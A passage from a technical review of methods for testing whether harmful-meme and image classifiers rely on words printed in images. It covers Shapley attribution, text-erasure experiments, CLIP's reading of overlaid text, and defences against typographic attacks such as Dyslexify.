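When a classifier also receives a transcript, the tester can treat the lettering and the transcript as one player and remove both together. The test still needs only four conditions, and it shows how much the classifier relies on the words, whether they come from the image or the transcript.

To find out which route matters, the tester needs three players (the picture, the lettering and the transcript) and eight conditions, because each player can be present or absent. A separate comment below the post would make a fourth player and raise the number to 16. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula for any number of players. For three, it works out as follows:

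credit = ⅓ × (gain when added first) + ⅙ × (gain when added second, after one of the others) + ⅙ × (gain when added second, after the remaining one) + ⅓ × (gain when added last)

Suppose a classifier scores a meme at 80 when its input includes the lettering, the transcript or both, and at 20 when it includes neither, whatever the picture shows. Of the 60-point rise, 30 points are credited to the lettering, 30 to the transcript and none to the picture. Erasing only the lettering would leave the score at 80 because the classifier would still have the transcript, even though the words account for the whole rise.

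### Methods that divide credit more finely

Some methods give credit to each word and each region of the image, then add up the totals for text and image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, treat every text token (a word or part of a word) and every image patch as a player. They hide tokens behind a mask symbol and turn the pixels of hidden patches black. The number of possible combinations doubles with each player, so they estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. They then calculate the share of text:

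text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

Φ_T is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of the text tokens, and Φ_I is the same sum for the image patches.

Because MM-SHAP ignores the signs of contributions, opposing effects add up instead of canceling out. Suppose a slur raises a harm score by 30 points and the rest of the caption, which condemns the slur, lowers it by 30. The caption has no overall effect on the score, but MM-SHAP counts 60 points of text contribution. MM-SHAP therefore measures how much the classifier responds to the parts of each input, whether they raise or lower the score. Because the result is a share, it also can't show whether the total response was large or small.

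Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP to work without accuracy because a model can use an input and still be wrong. If a classifier misses a harmful image with and without its caption, accuracy is zero both times and the caption seems to have had no influence, even if it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.45. Recall has the same problem, which is another reason to report raw scores alongside it. An operator still needs recall to know how many harmful images the classifier will miss.

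*MultiSHAP* (2025) goes further and calculates an interaction for each pair of an image patch and a text token. For the bleach meme, it might show that "Thirsty" raises the score only when the patch with the bottle is visible.

Permutation replaces an input with one from another example instead of hiding it. *Perceptual Score* (2021) measures how much accuracy falls as a result. Unlike a black patch, the replacement is realistic, but a caption from another meme may change the correct label by creating a new harmful combination or removing the original one. *SHAPE* (2022) criticizes the method for measuring only what an input adds when all the others are present. An ordinary text-removal test has the same limitation.

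Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each input value changed very slightly. They don't remove any input, so they may reveal little about what would happen if a whole caption disappeared. In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) added up the gradients for each input. They suggest that the image may have got more credit partly because their classifiers received 100 image regions per meme but an average of only 14 words. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by using fewer, larger image patches (usually 16) when the text is short.

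These methods often disagree. For LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, permutation gave 41.6 to the text and 32.5 to the image, while MM-SHAP split the credit almost evenly, with 51.5% for the text. On memes, gradients gave more credit to the image, but *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) found with Shapley values that the text contributed far more.

Hasić and colleagues tested several methods on classifiers for which they knew whether the image or the text should get more credit. They paired images of coloured digits with unrelated numbers in text, and trained one classifier to report the digit and another to report the number. The table gives the percentage of 100 image-text pairs for which each method gave more credit to the part that the classifier had to use. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values for parts of the input, and InterSHAP is the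 method used in the glioma study.

| Method | Classifier that needs the image (%) | Classifier that needs the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 |
| InterSHAP | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100 | 100 |

The gradient method favoured the image for both classifiers, and MM-SHAP favoured the text for both. Each method looks excellent on one of the classifiers, so testing a method on only one kind of classifier could be badly misleading. The two methods with perfect scores both treat each input as a single player. The test was very easy, because each classifier needed only one input and the images were simple. A method that fails it is hard to trust on memes, but passing is only weak evidence that a method would work on them.

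### Why words in the pixels count as image

All of these methods count only the classifier's text input as "text". If the words are part of the image, even an accurate method attributes their effect to the image.

Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier to label chest X-rays as normal or abnormal from the image and a written report. In 6% of cases, they added the letters "RVS" to the image as a hospital marker and made the marker a sign of an abnormal label. For inputs without the marker, their method gave 18.8% of the credit to the image and 71.7% to the text. When the marker was present and the classifier followed it, the image got 77.7% and the text 15.7%. Someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that the classifier had found something in the patient's chest, when it was responding to the three letters. In the edited images, the edits that changed the label were concentrated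 on the marker, which revealed the cause.

The interaction share also misses any combining of picture and words that happens within the image input, where the caption is still in the pixels. *InfMasking* (2026) reports average interaction shares below 10% on two meme datasets, MAMI and MUTE. The classifiers may have rarely combined the picture with the words, or they may have combined them using the image alone, which the method would count as a contribution from the image.

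Finer patches don't fully solve this, because a patch often contains both letters and background. A better solution is to use the text mask to divide the image into two players, the words and the picture. The text-free copy removes the lettering and keeps the picture. To make the text-only copy, the tester keeps the pixels inside the mask and replaces everything else with a plain background. A mask that follows the letter strokes works best, since a box would also keep pieces of the picture between the letters. If the lettering is hard to read against the new background, the tester can retype the words in a similar font and colour and use OCR to confirm that they are legible.

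## What image encoders do with words

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation among the safety-related fields that have adopted CLIP. A harm classifier built on a frozen CLIP encoder can use only what the encoder records about an image. If the encoder records a caption's words strongly and the scene behind them weakly, every classifier built on it can use the words more easily than the scene.

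Experiments on encoders show what a harm classifier could easily rely on, but the classifier on top of the encoder may learn to give the words little weight. Finding out what a particular classifier relies on requires testing that classifier.

### Erasing text from web images

In 2023, two research groups erased the text from web images and rescored the images with CLIP. This is the same edit used in a text-removal test, although both groups wanted better training data for models like CLIP, and the models they studied are now old.

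Lin and colleagues analysed LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions. They ran a text-spotting model called DeepSolo on the images and compared the words it found with each image's caption. About 55% of the images contained text, and in 61% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. Lin and colleagues call such captions "parrot captions". During training, CLIP can match a parrot caption to its image by recognising the words alone.

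The researchers then erased either all the text or only the shared words, and scored the copies with OpenAI's original CLIP. These are the mean scores:

| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Never contained text | 0.3223 |
| Contain text, unedited | 0.3358 |
| Only the words shared with the caption erased | 0.2993 |
| All text erased | 0.2974 |

Erasing only the shared words caused 95% of the total fall, and copies that kept their other text scored hardly better than copies with none. CLIP was therefore responding mostly to what the words were. Judging by the control copies, damage to the picture explains only about a quarter of the fall. Some images scored higher without their text, which suggests that unrelated words, such as a watermark, had made them match their captions less closely.

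The dataset probably exaggerates the effect. LAION includes only image-caption pairs that scored at least 0.28 on the same CLIP model, so images whose words matched their captions were more likely to be included. Harm classifiers also don't calculate a CLIP score, so these drops in CLIP score can't be converted into lost recall.

Lin and colleagues also tested where the ability to read comes from by training small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of three million image-caption pairs. They measured accuracy on ImageNet without further training, by having each model choose the best-matching category name for a photograph. A model trained on a random sample got 20.4% right, and one trained only on images with text got 7.1%. Text in the images lowered accuracy much more when the captions repeated it. Accuracy was 19.3% when the captions repeated none of the text in the images, and 1.2%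 when the images contained every word of their captions.

Different training data can make an encoder respond less to written words. The researchers trained one on 107 million pairs after discarding every image with detected text. They then rendered single words on blank backgrounds and measured how closely each image matched its word. The average similarity was 0.163 for the new model, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B. The new model was worse at recognising objects, scoring 52.6% on ImageNet against 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, although it had about a quarter as much training data. Such an encoder might suit a classifier for purely visual harms but would be a poor choice for detecting hateful memes.

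In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used text removal to filter training data. They first sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand according to what in the image matched the caption. Their filter detects the text in an image, covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and calculates the CLIP score between the altered image and the original caption. It then discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs.

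| What matched the caption | Share of the sample (%) | Discarded by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only, no text in the image | 46.7 | 76 of 234 |
| Text only | 20.7 | 95 of 103 |
| Both picture and text | 19.1 | 50 of 96 |
| Picture only, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8 | – |
| Neither | 3.7 | – |

The filter correctly discarded 92% of the images in which only the text matched the caption, because nothing in them fitted the caption once the text was covered. It also discarded 32% of the images that had a matching picture and no text. CLIP had given these images low scores from the start, and the filter had to discard half of all pairs, whatever their quality. Because these images had no text to cover, their scores did not change, so their removal is not evidence of reliance on words.

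The 50 discarded images in which both picture and text matched are harder to interpret. Their words may have accounted for much of the match, but the patches also covered part of the picture, and Maini and colleagues ran no control with patches placed elsewhere.

Covering the text produced better training data. With a pool of 64 million pairs, a model trained on the half that T-MARS kept reached 32.5% on ImageNet, while one trained on the whole pool reached 26.3%. Filtering by CLIP score without covering the text gave 25.7%, slightly worse than no filtering. In an experiment with constructed images, adding examples in which only the text matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as adding mislabelled ones. Adding images whose picture matched the caption raised accuracy by similar amounts with or without text.

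### A logo as a cue for garbage trucks

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a classifier inherits an encoder's response to text. Several of them had worked on the study of the horse photographs and their source tag. The figures given here come from the preprint. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work.

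A method called BiLRP divides the similarity between two encoded images among pairs of regions, one from each image. Applied to two photographs of garbage trucks, it showed that CLIP's similarity depended on a text logo in the lower left corner of both. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which were trained on images without captions, the similarity depended on the trucks.

The researchers also measured accuracy, because a few highlighted regions can't show how much a cue matters. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck, such as fire engines, pickups and garbage trucks. They tested each classifier on ordinary photographs and on copies that all carried the logo, so that the logo no longer indicated the kind of truck.

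| Encoder | Ordinary photographs (%) | Logo on every photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| CLIP with text features removed | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Trained on labelled images | 83.8 | 83.2 |

The classifier built on CLIP used text as a cue. If the logo had lowered accuracy only by hiding part of each truck, accuracy should have fallen with every encoder, but the other encoders lost at most 0.6 points. The loss with CLIP also almost disappeared when the researchers removed the features in one early layer that responded most to text. The classifier used the trucks as well, since it still got 80.5% right when most of the photographs had a misleading logo. The CLIP model tested was a ResNet-50, an older convolutional version.

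The same paper reports weaker evidence from a medical case. A COVID-19 classifier, built on a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, had a false-positive rate of 40% (10 of 25 scans) on chest X-rays from one of its two sources. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive scans to text-like annotations. But the sample is small, and the two sources differed in more than their annotations.

### Suppressing text reading inside a vision-language model

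Other experiments leave the image intact and change the model so that it reads the words badly or not at all. Researchers have tried this on vision-language models and on CLIP itself.

Steinberg and Gal used text-free copies to find where the signal from text lies in five vision-language models, then suppressed that signal while the models processed unedited images. These models work in layers. At each layer, every piece of the image and every word of the prompt has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. For each of 315 images, the researchers recorded the activations for the original and for the text-free copy and subtracted one from the other:

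Δh = h(original) − h(text-free)

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. If a few directions account for most of the variation, the signal from text is concentrated enough to remove. When the model processes a new image, the intervention subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the chosen directions:

h′ = h − α Σᵢ (h · pcᵢ) pcᵢ

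Here h is the original activation, pcᵢ is the i-th direction, with a length of 1, and α sets the strength. Steinberg and Gal used α = 1, which removes everything in the activation that lies along the direction, including any information about the picture. For example, if the activation is (5, 2) and the text direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). The intervention applies to every position in the input, so it alters the activations for both the user's question and the image.

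The approach made the models much worse at reading. Each model's largest drop in accuracy from intervening at a single layer ranged from 44.3 points for Phi-4 to 75.3 points for InternVL3.5-4B. To check for side effects, the researchers tested the models on counting objects, spatial relations, and general questions about photographs. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, before and after one intervention.

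| Model | Layers changed | Directions removed | Counting | Spatial relations | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | 5 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 5 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 5 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 3 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 1 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

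This intervention worked best on Qwen3-VL-4B, where it lowered reading accuracy by 56.2 points and spatial accuracy by only 2, and counting improved. Steinberg and Gal suggest that reading had been interfering with other visual processing.

The gain in counting is less certain than it looks. The paper reports 14 interventions on this model, and their effects on counting accuracy ranged from a gain of 6.9 points to a loss of 18.5. It also gives conflicting figures for some of them. For one that removed three directions from layers 17 to 20, one table implies a gain of 2.1 points and another lists a loss of 3.5. The intervention on layers 17 to 19 has the same counting figure in both tables, but it was still one of the best of the 14.

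The method failed on InternVL. Removing one direction at layer 2 lowered reading accuracy by 68.0 points, but it also lowered spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%. Removing five directions at that layer left spatial accuracy at 4.0%. A harm classifier damaged this badly would give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to captions.

Steinberg and Gal attribute the failure to how InternVL takes in images. All of its visual information enters at the first layer, so reading and general vision may still be entangled when the intervention acts. The Qwen models add visual information at several layers, and in the 4B and 8B versions, interventions about halfway through the model affect text reading most.

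Their own results suggest that the choice of layer explains at least part of the InternVL failure. Intervening on layers 19 to 22, which they treated as a control, lowered reading accuracy by 73.2 points and spatial accuracy by only 3.7. If those figures are right, reading and vision can be separated in InternVL too, but only in later layers.

Suppression was also incomplete in some models. Qwen3-VL-8B could read 92.0% of the test items before the intervention and 42.3% after the most effective intervention at a single layer. The directions came from everyday photographs, and their effect on other kinds of text varied. On OCRBench, which includes irregular and artistic lettering, Phi-4's accuracy fell by at most 4 points. Anyone testing with memes would therefore need to check how well the altered model still reads the captions. If it can read half of them, an unchanged harm score is weak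 evidence that the classifier ignores words.

### Switching off attention heads in CLIP

Dyslexify works on CLIP's image encoder to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone adds a misleading word to an image so that a model mislabels it. For example, the word "firearm" on a photograph of a banana may lead CLIP to label the image a firearm.

The method applies to versions of CLIP that divide the image into patches. These versions also have a class token, an extra position that summarizes the whole image. CLIP uses this summary to match images with captions. Information reaches the class token through attention heads, small components that each copy information from some positions to others. A head's attention to a position is how much information it takes from that position.

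Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layer at which information about words reaches the class token. They added the name of a wrong object to each photograph, then trained simple classifiers on the token's activation at every layer, some to predict the object and others to predict the added word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually across layers. Accuracy for words stayed low in the first half of the network, then rose sharply, reaching more than 99% at the final layer in every model tested. This pattern suggested that a few attention heads in the later layers might be adding the information about words.

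Dyslexify finds and removes these heads in four steps:

1. Score the heads. The researchers added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they calculated the share of the class token's attention to the image patches that fell on patches with text.
2. Rank the heads from the highest share to the lowest.
3. Switch off the heads one at a time, by setting what each adds to the class token to zero. A head stays off only if this improves accuracy on photographs with misleading words.
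4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary photographs has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

The next table gives results for five sizes of CLIP on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. For comparison, the "text blurred" column gives results for unmodified CLIP after the researchers detected the text with PaddleOCR and blurred it heavily. All figures except the number of heads are accuracies in percent.

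| Model | Heads switched off | Misleading words, unaltered CLIP | Misleading words, Dyslexify | Misleading words, text blurred | Ordinary photographs, unaltered CLIP | Ordinary photographs, Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
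| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly, by at most 0.7 points here and 1.7 on a collection of aircraft pictures. When CLIP had to pick the right word for an image from a short list, accuracy fell by 12 to 31 points, as intended. Some ability to read text remained, since ViT-H still chose correctly 51% of the time, down from about 64%.

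Blurring the text in the image worked better than Dyslexify at every model size, by 11 points for ViT-G, and barely affected accuracy on ordinary photographs. The added words were in standard fonts, which PaddleOCR finds easily, so blurring may be less successful on stylised memes. Hufe and colleagues note that blurring adds work for every image, while Dyslexify changes the model only once. Suppressing attention heads may therefore leave more of the words' influence in place than editing the pixels does.

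The same paper gives a clearer example of a specialised classifier inheriting CLIP's sensitivity to irrelevant text. WhyLesionCLIP is a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions. Adding misleading text to one set of melanoma images lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised accuracy on the altered images to 81.4% and left accuracy on the unedited images almost unchanged, at 84.4%.

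### Finding the heads with less data, and suppressing them less often

Two 2026 papers from a group at the University of Virginia try to improve on Dyslexify. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces Dyslexify's one-by-one search for attention heads to suppress, which needs labelled images. The new method takes many random directions in each head's output and calculates which image patches would strengthen the output along each direction if the head attended to them more. It suppresses the heads for which those patches mostly contain text. Finding these heads takes 1,280 unlabelled images and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

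Average accuracy across five CLIP models and four collections of images with misleading text was 75.5%, compared with 69.4% for Dyslexify given the same small amount of source data. On ordinary photographs, it was 81.0%, compared with 81.3% for Dyslexify and 81.5% for unaltered CLIP. Two of the collections have fewer than 200 images each, so small differences on them mean little.

The gains are very small in vision-language models. Liu and colleagues suppressed similar heads in the image encoders of seven models and asked the models questions about images with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in the Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 to 1.7 in Gemma 3, and 0.2 or less in InternVL3.5. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Dyslexify stops words from reaching the class token, but many vision-language models also use the patches, which still carry information about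 the text. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off each chosen head at every position, but the improvement was still slight. A tester can't assume that a method that works on a CLIP-based meme classifier will also work on a safety guard built from a vision-language model.

Most of these methods suppress the same heads on every image, which can damage the encoder's processing of images that contain no text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring how much each chosen head normally adds to the class token on text-free images, then suppressing the head only when its contribution is unusually large.

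They also have a new way to find the heads. A separate model breaks each head's output into features, and they collect the images that activate each feature most. If the feature represents an object such as a duck, CLIP gives those images similar encodings. If it represents lettering, the images may have little in common except text, and their encodings differ. Heads with many features of the second kind are likely to be reading. These are their average accuracies, in percent, over five CLIP models:

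| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| New selection, always suppressed | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| New selection, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The last three columns are collections of images with misleading text. Suppressing heads only when they are unusually active avoids most of the performance loss on ordinary photographs but reduces protection by 2 to 6 points. In a harm test, this version would interfere less with how pictures without text are processed. But it might miss a caption too small to produce an unusually strong response, and the classifier would then still have access to the words.

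### Using suppression to test a harm classifier

None of these papers applied suppression to a harm classifier. The melanoma classifier comes closest because it is also a specialised model built on CLIP. But a harm classifier should take some text into account, such as a slur or a threatening caption, and the melanoma task has no text like that.

Suppression would solve several problems with text-free copies. It leaves no gap to fill, so the picture stays undamaged and the meme keeps its layout. If the output changes even though the caption is still there, the classifier was probably responding to the caption's meaning and not just to the presence of a band of white capitals.

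The correct label stays the same because the words are still in the image. But a classifier that can't recognize text will miss a slur printed across a landscape, so the tester should still measure recall on images that are harmful because of the picture.

The new risk is damage to the model, because heads and directions that carry text may also carry other information, as the InternVL results show. An intervention that lowers spatial accuracy by 44 points could easily make a classifier miss a picture of a beating. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, which a classifier's operator rarely has when another company runs the model.

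A natural control for switching off the heads that attend most to text is to switch off the same number of random heads, much like erasing matched patches from a picture. When Steinberg and Gal removed the 93 heads that attended most to text in Qwen3-VL-4B, reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points and counting accuracy rose by 5.0. Removing 93 random heads lowered reading accuracy by 2.1 points and counting accuracy by 6.8, averaged over ten draws. Removing random heads can therefore do more general damage than removing the chosen ones, so this control may overstate the side effects of suppressing text.

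Text-free copies check for those side effects more directly, because they have no words to read. Suppose an unaltered classifier has a recall of 90% on a set of images that are harmful because of the picture, and 65% on their text-free copies. With reading suppressed, its recall is 68% on the originals and 64% on the copies. Suppression lowers recall by 22 points when the words are present and by 1 point when they are absent, so about 21 points of the loss come from not reading the words. If matched-patch copies also give a net effect of about 21 points, the evidence is much stronger than either method provides alone, because damage to the picture and damage to the model are unlikely to produce the same number by chance.

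## Results on meme classifiers

Few studies erase the words from harmful memes and then retest a classifier, and the closest example uses neither matched-patch copies nor relabelling. Other experiments estimate how much the image and the text each contribute, or withhold the transcript but leave the words in the picture. Jennifer and colleagues trained classifiers on memes with and without text, but those were different memes, not edited copies. The most thorough text-removal study of memes is about figurative meaning rather than harm.

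### Nepali hate memes with the words blurred

In *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026*, Wagle, Khanal and Adhikari (2026) compared hate classifiers on 1,068 Nepali memes from a research competition, about two thirds of them hateful. They located the words with Tesseract, an OCR program, and blurred them. They apparently trained separate classifiers on the original and the blurred images. Some classifiers also received a transcript, which the blurring did not affect.

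The table gives accuracy and macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes.

| What the classifier received | Macro-F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.6455 | 72.4 |
| Original image only | 0.5952 | 67.9 |
| Blurred image only | 0.5535 | 63.4 |
| Transcript and original image | 0.6834 | 70.1 |
| Transcript and blurred image | 0.6436 | 70.1 |

Blurring the words lowered macro-F1 by about 0.04, with or without a transcript. With blurred images, the combined classifier did no better than one using the transcript alone. One explanation is that the images had helped mainly because of the words in them.

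The differences are too small to support that. Wagle and colleagues describe the scores as cross-validated, but every accuracy they report for this task equals a whole number of memes out of 134, so the scores probably come from a single test set of that size. If so, the image-only classifier got 91 memes right before blurring and 85 after, while the combined one got 94 right both times. A net loss of 6 is significant in McNemar's test only if fewer than 10 answers changed in total. Two separately trained classifiers would normally differ on more than that.

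The editing may also have been incomplete, because a blur can leave large captions readable and Tesseract may have missed some words. On English memes, *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* reports word error rates of 81% for Tesseract and 52% for PaddleOCR, although these rates include words that the software found but misread. The classifier may also have used the blurred patches as a cue. Wagle and colleagues report that the classifier with blurred images relied on the amount of text (a correlation of 0.31) and the weight of the lettering (0.29). If that is right, the patches still showed roughly how much text each meme had contained.

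The choice of encoder limits what the test can show about other memes. The classifiers used CLIP, which learned mostly from English captions and probably recognizes little text in Devanagari, the script of Nepali. Blurring may therefore have removed the appearance of the text more than its meaning, and a similar classifier could lose much more performance on English memes. The classifiers were also fairly weak. Wagle and colleagues came fourth in the competition, and the second-placed system, described in *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), adapted a vision-language model and reached an F1 of 0.797.

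The test could be run more cleanly on Hateful Memes. Kiela and colleagues saved each meme as an SVG as well as an ordinary image, so that the text could later be moved or removed. Anyone with the SVG files could delete a caption exactly, without using a text detector or filling in the area behind the text.

### Erasing words to help a classifier

Erasing the words from the image improved the accuracy of PromptHate, a hateful-meme classifier introduced in *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (2023). PromptHate first turns the image into a written description, and a language model then judges that description together with the meme's own text. The researchers used ClipCap to describe both the original memes and memes with the words erased, then compared the two sets of descriptions.

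| Image used for the description | Hateful Memes, accuracy (%) | Hateful Memes, AUROC | HarMeme, accuracy (%) | HarMeme, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original meme | 70.08 | 80.38 | 81.94 | 88.56 |
| Words erased | 72.98 | 81.45 | 84.47 | 90.96 |

When the words were left in the image, ClipCap tended to caption it as a meme, with a comment instead of a description of the scene. ClipCap builds on CLIP, so this fits the evidence that CLIP's output can reflect the text in an image at the expense of the scene. The language model received the words separately whether or not they had been removed from the image.

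Other studies remove the words without making this comparison. *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (2021) removes them so that other software can better identify the people and objects in the picture. Rehman and colleagues also remove the words from every image before passing it to their misogyny classifier, so their image-only version is closer to text-free than most.

The image-only version scored 69.1% on MAMI, a collection of memes about women whose test set has equal numbers of misogynous and harmless memes. A text-only version scored 72.5%, and the full classifier scored 87.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the pictures contained some evidence about the label. But the image-only version flagged about two thirds of the test memes, so it raised many false alarms.

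The labels describe the original memes, including their words, so the 69.1% may partly come from recognizing harmless pictures that people often caption with insults. Rehman and colleagues also did not train a version on uncleaned images, so the result doesn't show how much the words in the pixels would have added.

### Does the image or the text contribute more?

Two studies of hateful-meme classifiers reached opposite conclusions about whether the image or the text matters more, but their methods and classifiers differed. Hee and colleagues found that the image contributed more in all four classifiers they examined. Aggarwal and colleagues attributed an average of 83% of the contribution to the text.

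| | Hee and colleagues | Aggarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Two versions each of ViLBERT and VisualBERT | One design, trained separately on each dataset |
| How they combine image and text | In the network's internal layers | Near the end, by joining RoBERTa text features to ResNet image features |
| Memes | 500 from Hateful Memes | HarMeme, MAMI and Hateful Memes |
| Attribution method | Gradients | Shapley values |
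| Words in the image | Left in | Left in |
| Result | Image 4.1 to 7.7, text 3.0 to 3.2 | Text 83% on average |

The attribution methods alone could produce much of this disagreement. Hee and colleagues used one gradient for each word or image region. They scaled the gradients by their magnitude, then added them up for each input.

Hee and colleagues acknowledge that having 100 image regions per meme and only about 14 words may have favoured the image. The scaling may have made this worse. If they scaled each input's gradients to an overall length of 1, as their description suggests, the largest possible sum for n gradients is √n, or about 3.7 for 14 words and 10 for 100 regions. The text's sum could then hardly have exceeded the image's, however strongly the classifier responded to the text. The sum would mainly measure how evenly the response was spread over the words or regions, and would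 be a poor measure of which input mattered more.

Aggarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each image into roughly as many patches as the text had tokens. But they used MM-SHAP, which may also be biased. In the coloured-digit test by Hasić and colleagues, MM-SHAP usually rated the text as more important, while a gradient method usually rated the image as more important, regardless of which input the classifier needed. The results of the two meme studies differ in the way that would be expected from this test. An earlier study of COVID-19 memes, mentioned by Aggarwal and colleagues, also used gradients and found the image twice as important as the text.

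The classifiers probably also account for some of the difference. Aggarwal and colleagues paired a strong language model with a conventional image network, and a similar image network alone had barely beaten guessing on Hateful Memes. A classifier with poor image features is likely to rely on text. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) found that text-only classifiers outperformed image-only ones even with newer image networks. On a collection of Arabic memes labelled for propaganda, text-only classifiers reached an average macro-F1 of 0.482, compared with 0.267 for image-only ones, and they also did better on Hateful Memes. With CLIP, however, image-only classifiers do better on Hateful Memes, which Burbi and colleagues attribute partly to CLIP's ability to capture overlaid text.

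The conflict between the two studies probably comes more from their methods and classifiers than from their choice of memes, because both used Hateful Memes and Aggarwal and colleagues found a high text share on all three of their datasets. The words left in the pixels probably explain little of it either. They could have raised the share credited to the image in both studies, but neither used an image network known for reading text. Applying both methods to the same classifier would test this explanation, and erasing the words from its images would avoid having to choose between the methods.

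Words clearly influenced some of the errors that Hee and colleagues examined. VisualBERT flagged as hateful a harmless meme that showed a woman and read "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". The words "dishwasher" and "sandwich" pushed strongly towards that label. In another false alarm, about goat meat in Islamic countries, the word "Islamic" had little connection to any region of the image. These are only two examples, but they show that a larger total for the image does not rule out a shortcut based on words.

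### Whether only the text generalises

Aggarwal and colleagues also concluded that only the text helps hateful-meme classifiers work on new datasets. The classifiers certainly transferred badly. For instance, VisualBERT trained on MAMI scored a macro-F1 of 0.85 on MAMI but 0.39 on HarMeme.

The researchers then trained a text-only BERT classifier on about 107,000 posts from nine hate speech datasets and applied it to the words in the memes. It scored 0.48 on HarMeme, 0.53 on MAMI and 0.52 on Hateful Memes. These results were close to the best scores of 0.57, 0.60 and 0.53 from classifiers that used both text and images and were trained on other meme datasets.

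This does not show that pictures fail to generalise, because the text-only classifier had at least ten times as many training examples and the comparison included no image-only classifier. Kirk and colleagues had found that a CLIP classifier with no transcript did about as well on Pinterest memes as on Hateful Memes. But CLIP can read captions, so that result doesn't show that pictures generalise either. Testing the CLIP classifier on text-free copies of memes from both collections could show whether its performance carried over because of the pictures or the captions.

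A second experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues gives better evidence, because it compares predictions directly. They took 100 hateful memes showing well-known people and made two harmless versions of each, one with new words and one with a different person. The table gives the macro-F1 of their RoBERTa and ResNet classifier on each set.

| Training data | New words, same picture | New person, same words |
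|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| MAMI | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| HarMeme | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The classifier performed much better when the words changed than when the person changed, except when it had been trained on HarMeme. The classifier seems to have depended heavily on the words. But recognising a change of person often requires identifying the person, which a conventional image network may not be able to do. A different change to the picture, such as removing a weapon, might have been easier for it to use.

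### Withholding the transcript but leaving the pixels

*Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* tests how classifiers perform when their text input is missing. The researchers used HarMeme's collections of COVID-19 and political memes. They withheld the transcript from a growing share of the test memes, keeping the proportions of harmful and harmless memes constant. They compared their own classifier with three existing ones and averaged the results over repeated training runs.

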